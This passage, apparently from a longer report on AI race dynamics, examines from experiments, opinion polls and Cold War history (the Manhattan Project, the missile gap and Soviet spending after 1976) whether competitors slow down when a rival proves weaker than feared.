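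The risk in the game also differs from the one that worries people about AI. A setback hurts only the player who suffers it, and a player who loses the race is safe. When a disaster can hurt everybody, falling behind doesn't protect anyone, and a rival's carelessness is a reason for alarm as well as a competitive threat. The participants were also individuals playing for a £2 prize, who didn't have to consider shareholders, voters or third competitors as a company or government does.

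### Whether leaders relax and laggards give up

Experiments on patent races, in which players spend money to reach a discovery first, let people choose how much to invest. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, had 94 people play 470 two-player races. In each round, a player could buy 0, 1 or 2 points of knowledge for 0, 0.2 or 0.8 units. The first to reach 16 points won 20 units. If both players invested in the same round, each got an extra point, which represented what companies learn from each other's research. Both players could see all past choices.

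The long races usually started near zero and the short ones at around 8 points. The table gives players' average effort on the scale from 0 to 2.

| Position at the start of the round | Long races | Short races |
|---|---|---|
| Tied | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Ahead | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Behind | 0.84 | 0.96 |

Leaders invested only about a tenth less than tied players, while followers invested about half as much. This broadly fits the simple contest model, which predicts that a leader eases off only a little and a clear laggard cuts back a lot.

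Kassab and Xie's theory predicts a much sharper change. Once the gap reaches two points, the follower should give up and the leader should continue at the low level of effort until the finish. But at that gap, real players usually kept competing, with followers choosing the highest effort 61 per cent of the time and leaders 73 per cent. At four points, followers invested nothing 53 per cent of the time, but leaders still chose the highest effort about half the time. So leaders often didn't feel secure, even with a lead that should have let them relax.

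Their data also suggest that leaders reduce their effort when a rival stops investing. For a given gap, leaders' effort was about half a point lower after a round in which at least one player had invested nothing than after a round in which both had invested. Leaders who were two to four points ahead almost always invested something, so the player who had stopped was probably the follower in most cases. However, points were useful only for winning, so these leaders had no other reason to keep investing, whereas an AI company can sell a better model even if its competitor has gone bankrupt.

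Laggards don't always give up, either. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002), an earlier patent-race experiment, found that leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, and that the race did not come close to a monopoly as the gap widened. Luck may explain the difference. In Zizzo's game, the same investment could produce more or less progress, so a follower could hope to catch up, while in Kassab and Xie's game each point of effort always produced one point of knowledge. AI research is closer to Zizzo's game in this respect, so a laggard is less likely to give up just because its budget is smaller.

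Neither experiment changed one player's budget to see how the other would react. *Contests with sequential moves* (2024) comes closer. Players competed in groups of three, and in some versions later movers could see what earlier movers had invested before making their own decisions. In theory, first movers should invest heavily to deter the others, and later movers should hold back. In the experiment, first movers invested no more than players who all decided at the same time, and later movers tended to match the investments they saw.

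If this carries over to larger rivalries, lower visible spending by one side should reduce the other side's spending by more than the simple contest model implies. But the players who moved first chose how much to invest, so a low investment may have reflected something else about the group. A stronger test would set their spending at random.

### What voters want when a foreign rival is racing

Governments also have to consider public opinion, and researchers can test whether news about a rival changes it. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a 2018 survey experiment in which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe told all their American respondents that the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for weapons, surveillance and other uses. Some respondents, chosen at random, then read one of three short news articles. The first urged heavy investment to stay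 ahead of China. The other two warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, one quoting Elon Musk and the other Stephen Hawking.

Only the Musk article made much difference. Agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI was 27 per cent lower among people who read it. The article about staying ahead of China had little effect, perhaps because everybody had just read about the billions being spent. No group read that China was spending less, so the experiment can't show whether that would have reassured people.

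Respondents on average weakly agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China. They also weakly agreed that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. The two answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so people who wanted more investment were about as likely as others to want cooperation. A voter who supports faster development because of China might therefore also support joint safety standards.

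A Gallup poll from spring 2025 suggests that the existence of a foreign programme increases public support for developing AI weapons. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that 39 per cent of Americans supported developing AI-enabled weapons, but 53 per cent did if another country was believed to be working on them. This does not show that support would fall to 39 per cent without a rival, since many people probably had China in mind when they answered the first question. The poll's question also covered only whether another country had a programme, so the results do not show how support would change if a rival halved its budget but kept its programme.

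RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that a spending cut would calm the public. In its survey of 2,000 Americans, people more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership in it but were no more or less worried about China taking the lead. RAND infers that this worry comes from people's views of China in general. If so, news about China's AI budget might do little to reduce it. The inference is plausible, but RAND did not test whether new information about Chinese AI would make people less worried.

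Voters may support a careful approach to AI even if China does not slow down. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 poll in which most American voters, when forced to choose, preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead as a result. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed people in seven countries, found the strongest support for regulating AI in China, Britain and the United States. Poll respondents face no consequences for their answers, however, and voters might feel differently if China did pull ahead.

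No published survey experiment appears to have varied how much people believe China is spending on AI. Researchers could easily run one by telling one randomly chosen group that China had halved its AI spending and another that China had not changed it, then asking separately how fast American companies should go and how strict the safety rules should be. A third group could read that China had cut its spending but was still keeping up, which would show whether people care about the money or the capability. *Attention beyond the battlefield* (2025) used a survey experiment to study how information about foreign military, cyber and nuclear developments affects American voters' preferences, and the same method would work for AI.

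## The atomic bomb and missile programmes after the rival proved weaker than feared

Players in the race experiments could see what their opponents were doing, but when the United States set out to build an atomic bomb in 1942, it had to guess what Germany was doing. Many of the scientists who joined the Manhattan Project feared that Nazi Germany would get the weapon first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to the project from Britain, wanted a bomb only to deter the Germans from using theirs. Miller (2005), in *Leaving Manhatten Project*, quotes the 1985 essay in which Rotblat wrote that he never envisaged using the bomb, even against Germany.

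Germany was hardly competing to build an atomic bomb, as Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, who study global catastrophic risks, explain in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022). In June 1942 Hitler decided against an all-out effort. Hitler's armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the physicists working on the bomb thought it would take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and the arms industry needed the raw materials and workers for other things.

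American intelligence took more than two years to find out that the German bomb programme was weaker than feared. The Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists, followed the Allied armies across Europe to learn how far German nuclear research had got. In November 1944, about eight months before the first American test, it captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and that its research was still at an early stage.

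### Why the bomb project carried on

Rotblat had doubted that the Germans could build a bomb first, since even the Americans were taking so long. In *Joseph Rotblat*, Stafforini quotes him as saying that he stayed because the Germans might still find a shortcut. When he learned in late 1944 that they had given up, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren's obituary in *Retrospective* calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds after it became clear that Germany would fail.

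A later extract from the same essay, in *Rotblat Account*, lists the reasons Rotblat's colleagues gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations would prove correct. Others believed that the bomb would save many American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. In Rotblat's view, the scientists who gave these reasons had a social conscience, while most of the others were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work.

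General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, apparently had a different rival in mind: the Soviet Union, which was then an American ally. Rotblat recalled him saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat published this 41 years later and did not vouch for the exact words, so it is weak evidence of official policy. But if he remembered the meaning correctly, nothing that Alsos found in Germany would have changed Groves's mind about the need for the bomb.

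Secrecy may partly explain why the scientists kept working. Intelligence officers forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving, and they agreed that he would say he was worried about his wife in Poland. Some of his colleagues may have worked through the winter without hearing that the German project had failed. But nobody could have feared a German bomb after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the scientists still tested theirs in July.

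By then the bomb's purpose had changed from deterring a German bomb to attacking Japan. Rotblat left because Germany had no bomb to deter, but the plan to use the weapon against Japan didn't depend on a nuclear rival. If anything, Japan's lack of a bomb made it easier for the United States to use one, because Japan could not retaliate with one.

The news also came too late to save much money, because by the end of 1944 the government had largely built the huge plants that made the bomb's explosive material. Belfield and Ruhl argue that better intelligence in 1942 could have reduced the need for the project, which took 0.4 per cent of American GDP in 1944, and delayed the arrival of nuclear weapons. That is plausible for scientists like Rotblat, who would have been harder to recruit, but the government might have wanted the bomb anyway, for use against Japan or as an advantage over the Soviet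 Union.

### The missile gap

The American missile programme is a better test, because news of the rival's weakness arrived while most of the missiles were still only plans.

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can carry a nuclear warhead from the Soviet Union to the United States in about half an hour. In 1957 American intelligence moved its expected date for the first Soviet ICBMs from 1960–61 to between mid-1958 and mid-1959, according to the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*. An estimate published by the CIA (1957) put the initial force at up to 10 prototypes. The Soviet Union could probably have 100 missiles about a year later, according to the same estimate, and 500 within two or at most three years of the first ones.

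These figures estimated what Soviet industry could do, but by 1960 the agencies were forecasting what it would do. In August 1960, according to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, they could not positively identify any operational launch site apart from the known test range. They had too little direct evidence to establish the size of the Soviet programme, so they relied partly on reasoning about Soviet strategy and what Soviet planners would want from their missiles. The head of Army intelligence objected that finding so little was itself evidence, and that dismissing it led to unrealistically high estimates.

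Air Force intelligence made the highest forecasts. Its chief believed that Soviet leaders were aiming for "decisive military superiority", not just the ability to deter an attack. The other agencies expected a substantial force but saw no sign of a crash programme. The table shows how the forecasts changed. It draws on the August estimate, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (February 1960) and the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The last row comes from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

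| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961, main estimate | Air Force estimate for 1961 | Launchers in mid-1963, main estimate | Air Force estimate for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 75–125 | about 250 |

(The main estimate in the August row is the CIA's.)

Even the sceptics, the Army and Navy, had guessed too high. In 1960 they expected 50 launchers by mid-1961, at least twice the number in the September estimate.

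The correction came largely from photographs taken by Corona, the first American spy satellites. The agencies concluded that the Soviet Union had found its first ICBM too cumbersome to deploy widely and was waiting for a smaller successor. Meanwhile it had built 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO targets in Europe. So the Soviet missile effort was large, but few of its missiles could reach the United States. Soviet propaganda had encouraged the earlier overestimate by exaggerating the country's ICBM strength.

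Belfield and Ruhl use a lower figure, quoting Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear strategist at RAND, who wrote that the 1961 estimate found exactly four Soviet ICBMs against about forty American ones, a ratio of ten to one. The estimate's range of 10 to 25 gives the United States a lead of about two to one to four to one. But Ellsberg's number may be closer to what the Soviets had deployed. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack*, a State Department estimate from October 1963, counted only four launchers for the first-generation missile. It also put the total Soviet force by then at 105 to 120 launchers, so the corrected forecast for 1963 was about right.

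### How many missiles to build

John F. Kennedy had campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. The National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment* describes a public that already feared for the country's safety in the missile age. Kennedy began to act on that fear within weeks of taking office, before the September correction. Shapley (2013), in *Promise and Power*, reports that he ordered faster production of the submarine-launched Polaris missile in January 1961 and announced a second increase, to 29 submarines and 464 missiles, in March.

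The biggest decision concerned Minuteman, a new ICBM that the Air Force would keep in scattered, reinforced underground silos. By November 1961 the Air Force had 600 on order, and it wanted 2,300 in silos by mid-1967 and another 300 on railway cars. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, proposed 900 in silos and 100 on rails. He set out his reasons in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, shortly after the new estimate appeared.

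His main argument was that extra missiles would achieve less and less. Under his middle set of assumptions for 1967, the United States, with 1,887 ICBMs and Polaris missiles, would destroy 79 per cent of the industrial floor space in large Soviet cities in retaliation for a Soviet attack. The Air Force and Navy proposals would together raise the number of missiles to 3,569, but the share destroyed would still be 79 per cent. He judged the larger force not worth the extra $10 billion over five years.

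The claim holds less well for military targets than for cities. In the same calculation, the larger force would destroy 25 per cent of reinforced Soviet missile sites, compared with 7 per cent for McNamara's force. Whether that was worth paying for depended on how many such sites there would be. McNamara's target list for 1967 allowed for 400 to 1,100 of them, plus 50 to 200 unprotected ICBM sites. Together they made up from a third to more than half of the list, which his staff had drawn from studies finished in June 1961, before the correction. He acknowledged that there was no evidence yet that the Soviets were reinforcing any of their sites.

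The *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* sums up the views of several senior officials. They accepted that McNamara had shown why the larger forces were unnecessary, but most thought his own proposal exceeded what military needs alone could justify. They pointed out that the same analysis suggested a smaller force would do, particularly given the more recent intelligence.

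Carl Kaysen, who worked on Kennedy's National Security Council staff, explains in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, a 1986 interview, how the smaller number came about. He examined the figures with the president's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, and others. They thought the United States needed missiles for two jobs. One was to deter an attack by keeping enough missiles safe to devastate Soviet cities in reply, which they believed fewer than 1,000 Minuteman missiles could do. The other was to destroy Soviet missiles and bombers before they could do more damage, and the number needed for that fell when the estimate of Soviet forces fell. They concluded that 500 or 600 would be enough, but the government adopted McNamara's figure of 1,000.

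The planned number later rose and then fell again. *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* reports that by the end of 1963 McNamara had cut his objective for mid-1969 from 1,300 to 1,200. Two years later, *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965) kept the force at 1,000.

| Date | Plan or proposal | Minuteman missiles |
|---|---|---|
| September 1961 | Air Force, for mid-1967 | 2,600 |
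| September 1961 | McNamara, for mid-1967 | 1,000 |
| Autumn 1961 | Kaysen, Wiesner and colleagues | 500–600 |
| Before December 1963 | McNamara, for mid-1969 | 1,300 |
| December 1963 | McNamara, for mid-1969 | 1,200 |
| November 1965 | Approved force | 1,000 |

### Whether the correction made a difference

The correction may have had some effect even though the United States kept building missiles, since it might have built even more if it had gone on believing in the gap. But the dates suggest a smaller effect than the large difference between McNamara's 1,000 missiles and the Air Force's 2,600 would imply.

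McNamara had already rejected the larger programme before the new September estimate existed, so the estimate can't have caused his cuts. On 18 September 1961 the Air Force chief of staff, Curtis LeMay, protested that a draft McNamara had sent out on 29 August cut several systems substantially below what the services had recommended (LeMay, 1961, *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18*).

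Earlier news may have contributed, because McNamara could see that the estimates had been falling since the spring. By early September the official figure for mid-1961 was 50 to 100 launchers, and a paper in the State Department's records describes even that as probably too high.

Still, his reasoning suggests they didn't matter much to his total. In his September draft, he put current Soviet strength at 25 to 50 launchers, above the new estimate, and expected 200 to 400 ICBMs by mid-1964. He then checked his plan against the Air Force's most pessimistic forecast and found that the two countries would have about 850 ICBMs each. He thought even that was acceptable, given the American advantage in bombers and submarines. If his plan was adequate against 850 Soviet missiles, he had room to cut it once he learned there were only a couple of dozen, but he didn't.

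Kaysen's explanation is political. McNamara had to consider what Kennedy and other Democrats had said during the campaign, and what the Air Force wanted. The Air Force had not accepted the lower estimate and was still asking for far more missiles. Kaysen was on the losing side of this argument and looking back after 25 years, but the November memorandum supports him. It warned that even McNamara's programme might require a major effort to change a widespread belief that national security required ever more missiles.

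The correction probably made it easier to refuse the Air Force. If the Soviets had still appeared to have 150 or 200 missiles in place and hundreds more on the way, Congress would have been more likely to side with LeMay. The correction also strengthened the case for placing new orders more slowly. McNamara asked for 100 more silo-based missiles in the 1963 budget, while the Air Force wanted 600. He planned for annual spending on long-range nuclear forces to fall from $9.3 billion in fiscal 1962 to $4.1 billion in 1967. But missiles can be kept for years once bought, so the force would grow even as spending fell. Under his plan, the number of American ICBMs and Polaris missiles would rise from 122 in mid-1961 to 1,887 six years later.

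The correction probably helped to limit the programme, but by much less than the fall in the Soviet threat might suggest. If the president's analysts were right, a government that cared only about Soviet forces would have built around half as many Minuteman missiles. In Richardson's terms, much of the programme came from g, the motives unrelated to the rival's effort.

LeMay's letter shows another reason why a weaker rival may not lead to restraint. He accused McNamara's staff of assuming a Soviet threat of "unrealistic dimensions" and overstating how many protected American missiles the next Soviet ICBM could destroy, yet he wanted more American missiles. This makes sense if the aim is to be able to disarm the enemy, because a small force is easier to destroy than a large one. McNamara thought disarming the Soviets was almost certainly impossible, since they could hide missiles in submarines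 and protect others in silos. He also thought that trying would put them in an intolerable position and risk provoking an arms race. LeMay replied that a force able to disarm the Soviets was infeasible "only if we choose to regard it as such".

McNamara wanted weapons that would give a president more time. He preferred missiles in silos and submarines to bombers partly because bombers had to take off early in a war to survive, whereas commanders could hold protected missiles back and use them deliberately. That reason applied whether the Soviets had 20 launchers or 200, so it is hard to attribute his preference to the discovery that they had fewer than feared.

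### Whether the fear was reasonable

Belfield and Ruhl argue that in both cases leading American experts believed they were racing a dangerous opponent and "sprinted" when they did not need to. Both programmes did harm beyond their financial cost. The Soviet Union built its own bomb sooner because it stole secrets from the American project. The rush to build ICBMs hastened the point at which a president would have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. Several participants later called their part in these programmes the greatest mistake of their lives.

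They expect countries to be prone to the same error about AI, because progress in it is hard to verify from outside. They cite the engineer Missy Cummings, who argues that a country could fake such progress fairly easily and lead others to spend heavily on copying abilities that nobody has. Soviet propaganda about ICBMs had a similar effect on the United States, although ICBMs were real weapons.

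The best reply is that people have to act on what they know at the time. An unnecessary bomb project would have wasted money, but losing a nuclear race to Hitler could have been much worse. In 1942 it was sensible to assume that a country with Germany's physicists might succeed. Belfield and Ruhl agree that American scientists were "surely right" to press for the project that year. Rotblat, who later left the project on principle, stayed as long as he thought Germany might find a shortcut to the bomb.

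Intelligence agencies can also underestimate a rival. The CIA's *Part II Soviet Strategic Force Development from Intentions and Capabilities* concludes that forecasters in the 1960s underestimated how much the Soviet leadership would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments. By October 1972 the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,527 ICBM launchers, according to a declassified paper published by The Black Vault. An American official who had ordered extra missiles in 1961 could have cited that number as evidence that the order was right.

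But the Soviets may have built so many partly because the Americans had. In November 1961, Kennedy's advisers asked whether a force larger than the United States needed for retaliation would lead Moscow to start a major build-up that it might otherwise avoid. They admitted that the question was hard to analyse with any confidence, and it still is, because nobody can observe what the Soviets would have done if the United States had stopped at 600.

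The reply is much stronger for the years before September 1961 than for the decisions that followed. By then the United States could safely wait. According to the new estimate, the Soviets could add 100 or possibly 150 launchers a year from about 1963, and American intelligence would detect the construction. McNamara was expanding the Minuteman factories to make more than 60 missiles a month, and expected to need about 26 months to get additional missiles into silos.

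If the United States had stopped at the 600 missiles already on order and the Soviets had then built at the highest rate, the Soviets could have added 325 launchers in 26 months. That would have given them 450, starting from the 125 that the estimate allowed for in mid-1963, or 575, starting from the Air Force's forecast of 250. The United States would still have been ahead in ICBMs, even without its older Atlas and Titan missiles. This rough calculation assumes prompt detection and ignores how many missiles would survive an attack, but it shows that uncertainty was a better reason to keep the factories ready than to fill another 400 silos.

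Belfield and Ruhl recommend collecting more intelligence about rivals and assessing it soberly. The agencies did that in 1961. Kaysen recalled that officials turned the evidence "inside out and upside down" and became increasingly sure that the United States was well ahead. The Air Force rejected the finding. The government accepted it but still built the 1,000 missiles.

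## The Soviet spending slowdown after 1976 and the collapse of 1991

By the 1970s American satellites could count Soviet missile silos, but they couldn't show how much Moscow spent on defence. The single figure Moscow published each year was far too low to be believable, so the CIA made its own estimates, which cover both the slowdown and the collapse. From about 1976 Soviet military spending grew only about half as fast as before, but the United States still went on to a huge peacetime build-up. After 1989 Soviet military power collapsed, and American military spending fell by almost a third.

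### How the CIA put a price on Soviet forces

The CIA estimated Soviet military spending with what it called the building-block approach. Analysts listed what the Soviet armed forces had and did, from soldiers and tanks to bases and flying hours, then priced each item and added up the results. When they used American prices, the total showed what it would cost the United States to field the same forces. The CIA explained in 1977 that these dollar figures did not measure what Moscow spent. To assess the burden of defence on the Soviet economy, analysts repeated the calculation with their best estimates of Soviet rouble prices.

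Suppose the Soviet Union buys 1,000 tanks a year. If an American factory would charge $1 million for each, the dollar estimate is $1 billion. If analysts believe a Soviet factory charges 250,000 roubles for each, the rouble estimate is 250 million. If they then learn that the real price is 500,000 roubles, the rouble estimate doubles, but the dollar estimate and the number of tanks stay the same.

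In 1976, the CIA roughly doubled its rouble estimate of Soviet defence spending and raised defence's share of Soviet output from 6–8 per cent to 11–13 per cent. Most of the increase came from higher estimates of Soviet prices. The CIA had discovered that Soviet arms factories were less efficient than it had thought, which should have mildly reassured the United States in a long competition. But the revision also suggested that Soviet leaders would make enormous sacrifices for military power, and people who wanted a bigger American defence budget drew that lesson. *The Reagan Defense Budget*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, cited William T. Lee, a former CIA analyst whose work had pushed the agency towards its revision. Lee estimated that the Soviet procurement budget had grown by 14 per cent a year since 1970, a rate that doubles a budget in a little over five years.

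The dollar estimates had a different weakness. They priced Soviet soldiers, who were largely conscripts earning almost nothing, at American military wages. A pay rise for American soldiers therefore made the Soviet army look more expensive.

Estimates for the same year could also change a good deal. The CIA's *A Dollar Cost Comparison of Soviet and US Defense Activities 1966-76* put the cost of Soviet activities in 1976 at about $120 billion in 1975 prices, a third more than the United States spent. A later CIA comparison, in 1983 prices, put the gap for 1976 at 50 per cent. New prices and new information can explain the difference, but officials who compared the two reports could easily have thought that the Soviet Union was pulling further ahead.

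### The slowdown, and who believed it

In 1983 the CIA told Congress that Soviet spending had grown by only 2 per cent a year from 1978 to 1981, compared with 4 to 5 per cent in the previous ten years. It also reported that weapons procurement had hardly grown since 1976. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency saw no slowdown and put annual growth over the previous decade at 6 to 7 per cent, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *CIA, Pentagon disagree on Soviet arms spending* (1983).

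The difference between 2 and 6.5 per cent annual growth becomes large over several years. If Soviet spending was 100 in 1976, it would reach 115 by 1983 at the lower rate and 155 at the higher rate.

Other evidence soon favoured the CIA. Mather's *N.A.T.O. finds Soviet defence budget low* described in 1984 a confidential NATO study, which found that Soviet spending had grown at less than half the rate Western governments had supposed. Its estimate of 2 to 2.5 per cent a year since 1976 was lower than the increases the United States and Britain were then making. By March 1986 the DIA had issued a joint report with the CIA. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*, the report found that total spending grew by 2 per cent a year between 1974 and 1985, half the rate of the previous decade, and that procurement grew by about 1 per cent a year for most of that period.

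The table compares these estimates with American defence spending. The American figures are approximate changes after inflation, based on the White House budget office's historical tables.

| Fiscal years | American defence spending | Soviet defence spending, by CIA and joint estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–76 | Fell by about 40% | Grew by 4–5% a year for most of the period |
| 1976–80 | Rose by about 4% in total | Grew by about 2% a year |
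| 1980–85 | Rose by about a third | Grew by about 2% a year |
| 1985–89 | Rose by about 12% | Grew by about 3% a year |
| 1989–98 | Fell by almost 30% | Fell, then collapsed |

In 2000 prices, the United States spent about $270 billion in 1980, $360 billion in 1985 and $400 billion in 1989.

Until 1989, American and Soviet military spending rarely rose or fell together. The United States cut its spending for eight years while the Soviet Union raised its own. Part of the American cut came from the end of the Vietnam War, but by 1972 American spending was below its 1966 level, so the United States had also cut other things. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, complained in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". The CIA later estimated that the Soviet build-up had already slowed by half by then. The United States was about to start its own build-up.

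### Why the American build-up continued

This is partly because American officials learned of the slowdown late. It began around 1976, but the CIA did not report it until 1983. President Carter raised the defence budget in his last two years, and President Reagan, who took office in 1981, raised it much faster. The officials who planned the first years of this build-up believed that Soviet spending was still growing at its old rate, so they could not have taken the slowdown into account.

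But Congress gave the Pentagon another increase, well above inflation, for fiscal 1985, the first full budget cycle after the CIA's report. Some members may have sided with the DIA, which still disputed the slowdown, as the Air Force had rejected the lower missile estimate in 1961. In February 1985 a congressional committee released testimony on the Soviet economy, including the slower growth in military spending. The next day the CIA (1985) issued a press release headed "CIA analysis shows Soviet defense spending exceeds that of U.S." to correct what it considered a narrow view of the Soviet build-up.

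The CIA had a point, because slower growth in spending did not mean that the Soviet Union had fewer weapons. For example, an army that has long bought 1,000 tanks a year and scraps each one after 20 years owns 20,000. If it raises its purchases to 1,500 a year and holds them there, its procurement is flat, but it still buys 500 more tanks each year than it scraps. The army will keep growing for 20 years, until it has 30,000 tanks.

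The growth of the Soviet budget doesn't matter to a general who might have to fight Soviet tanks. So the Pentagon's yearly booklet *Soviet Military Power*, first published in 1981, focused on the weapons that the Soviets were fielding. The Heritage Foundation also stressed that the Soviet Union had more weapons of almost every kind, and it calculated that the Soviets had outspent the United States by a total of $440 billion over the decade to 1981. Such a total keeps growing as long as one side spends more, even if the yearly gap is shrinking.

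By the CIA's estimates, the gap between yearly Soviet and American spending fell from 50 per cent in 1976 to about 15 per cent in 1983, when the Soviet programme would have cost $235 billion at American prices and the United States spent $204 billion. The size of the Soviet arsenal can justify a large American budget, but it doesn't explain why the budget took no account of the slowdown. If planners had expected Soviet procurement to keep growing and learned that it had been flat for seven years, they should have lowered their forecasts of Soviet forces for 1990, and some of the American weapons meant to match those forces should have become unnecessary.

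American politics is the remaining possible explanation for the buildup. Reagan had campaigned on rebuilding the armed forces, and the public had wanted it too. In the General Social Survey, a long-running national poll, more than half of Americans said in 1980 that the country spent too little on defence, but only about a quarter said so in 1983. Voters were probably responding to events rather than to estimates of Soviet procurement. In 1979 and 1980 they had watched Iranian revolutionaries hold American diplomats hostage and Soviet troops invade Afghanistan, and by 1983 they had seen several large increases in the defence budget.

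The end of the build-up is the best evidence that the Soviet budget did not control the American one. The Pentagon's budget authority, the permission Congress gives it to commit money, peaked in fiscal 1985 and then fell behind inflation every year for the rest of the decade. Actual spending rose until 1989 because the Pentagon takes years to pay for the ships and aircraft it orders. Congress was worried about the federal deficit, and in December 1985 it passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which threatened automatic cuts if the government missed its deficit targets, with half of them to come from defence. Meanwhile Soviet spending was still growing, if anything slightly faster than before. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Must Do More to Reach Arms Cut Goal, U.S. Says* describes a joint CIA and DIA report from April 1989 that found growth of roughly 3 per cent in 1988, in line with the previous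 several years.

So American military budgets grew fastest when Soviet military spending was growing slowly, and began to shrink when Soviet growth was picking up. Without fear of the Soviet Union, there would hardly have been an American build-up at all. But the invasion of Afghanistan probably did more to create that fear than any figure for Soviet spending. Changes in Soviet spending probably also did less to relieve it than Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985. The better relations that followed may have made Congress's cuts easier to accept.

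### Whether bad estimates caused the build-up

In his 1994 article *Politics, Military Spending, and the National Welfare*, the economist Franklyn Holzman argued that the CIA's exaggerated estimates of Soviet spending led the United States to spend $500 billion to $800 billion more on defence than it should have between 1979 and 1988. He put the excess for 1988 alone at about $80 billion, more than a quarter of that year's defence spending. A committee had by then reviewed and criticised the agency's work, but Holzman thought its criticisms too lenient.

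Other specialists agreed that the estimates influenced the budget. In *CIA estimates of Soviet military expenditure*, a RAND paper on the public dispute, Becker (1980) wrote that their important bearing on American military spending made them politically sensitive. Soviet secrecy and the CIA's reluctance to reveal its methods made the dispute hard for outsiders to settle. Critics also attacked the agency from opposite sides. On one side, the DIA and Lee thought it was missing much of the Soviet build-up.

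Holzman may be right that the estimates were too high, but his figure for the waste depends on how Washington would have reacted to lower ones. In 1983 the CIA cut its estimate of growth in Soviet military spending by more than half, and the American military budget rose again. The agency's figures from 1976 to 1983 seem to have helped people who already wanted more weapons, and the correction did little to help their opponents. A lower estimate in 1979 might have trimmed the build-up, but it is hard to believe that it would have cut the 1988 budget by a quarter.

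### What changed after 1989

In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million men, and in January 1989 he promised to reduce the defence budget by 14 per cent. American agencies were sceptical at first. In an April 1989 report they noted that Soviet military spending was still growing twice as fast as the economy, and they warned, according to the Los Angeles Times, that the West had no real way of monitoring cuts in military research.

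Within a year the communist governments of Eastern Europe had fallen, and Soviet troops were starting to leave. In August 1990 President George H. W. Bush announced a plan to cut the American armed forces by about a quarter over five years. Soviet spending had only just begun to fall, and the Soviet Union would survive for another 16 months, so Bush was responding mainly to the reduced threat of war rather than to the Soviet budget. A Soviet attack on Western Europe through Germany, the most dangerous war that American forces had prepared for, was becoming impossible.

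The Pentagon's *Quadrennial Defense Review* of 1997 reported that since 1985 the US defence budget had fallen by 38 per cent, the size of the forces by 33 per cent and weapons procurement by 63 per cent. But the budget had already shrunk by more than a tenth by 1990, largely because of the deficit, so roughly a third of its total decline came before the Soviet collapse could have caused it. Defence spending also fell from about 6 per cent of US output in the mid-1980s to about 3 per cent in the late 1990s, partly because the economy grew.

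American military research and development fell by roughly a quarter between the late 1980s and the mid-1990s, much less than procurement. The United States could easily stop buying tanks because it already had thousands of good ones and could restart production if a new enemy appeared. Recovering from ten years without research would have been harder. So even losing its only serious military rival slowed the country's development of new weapons less than it slowed their purchase.

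Four things distinguish this fall from the one after 1976, and each of them made it harder to dismiss:

- **Size:** after 1976 the Soviet Union merely increased its spending more slowly. In 1992 alone Russia cut its weapons purchases by about two-thirds.
- **Visibility:** the earlier slowdown existed only in estimates that two American agencies disputed. Everybody could see whole armies going home from Germany and Poland, and under a 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, Western inspectors could count the tanks that remained.
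- **Duration:** a government can reverse a cut in next year's budget, but Russia could not easily have recovered its allies in Eastern Europe or the 14 other republics that became independent countries.
- **Intent:** Gorbachev, and then President Boris Yeltsin of Russia, wanted American help with their economies. Washington no longer assumed that Moscow would use any advantage it gained.

Since all four changed within about three years, nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. The timing suggests that intent and visibility mattered more at first, because Bush announced his plan before the largest spending cuts and before anyone could know how long Soviet weakness would last. The later cuts, under President Clinton, probably owed more to the size of the collapse and to growing confidence that it would last.

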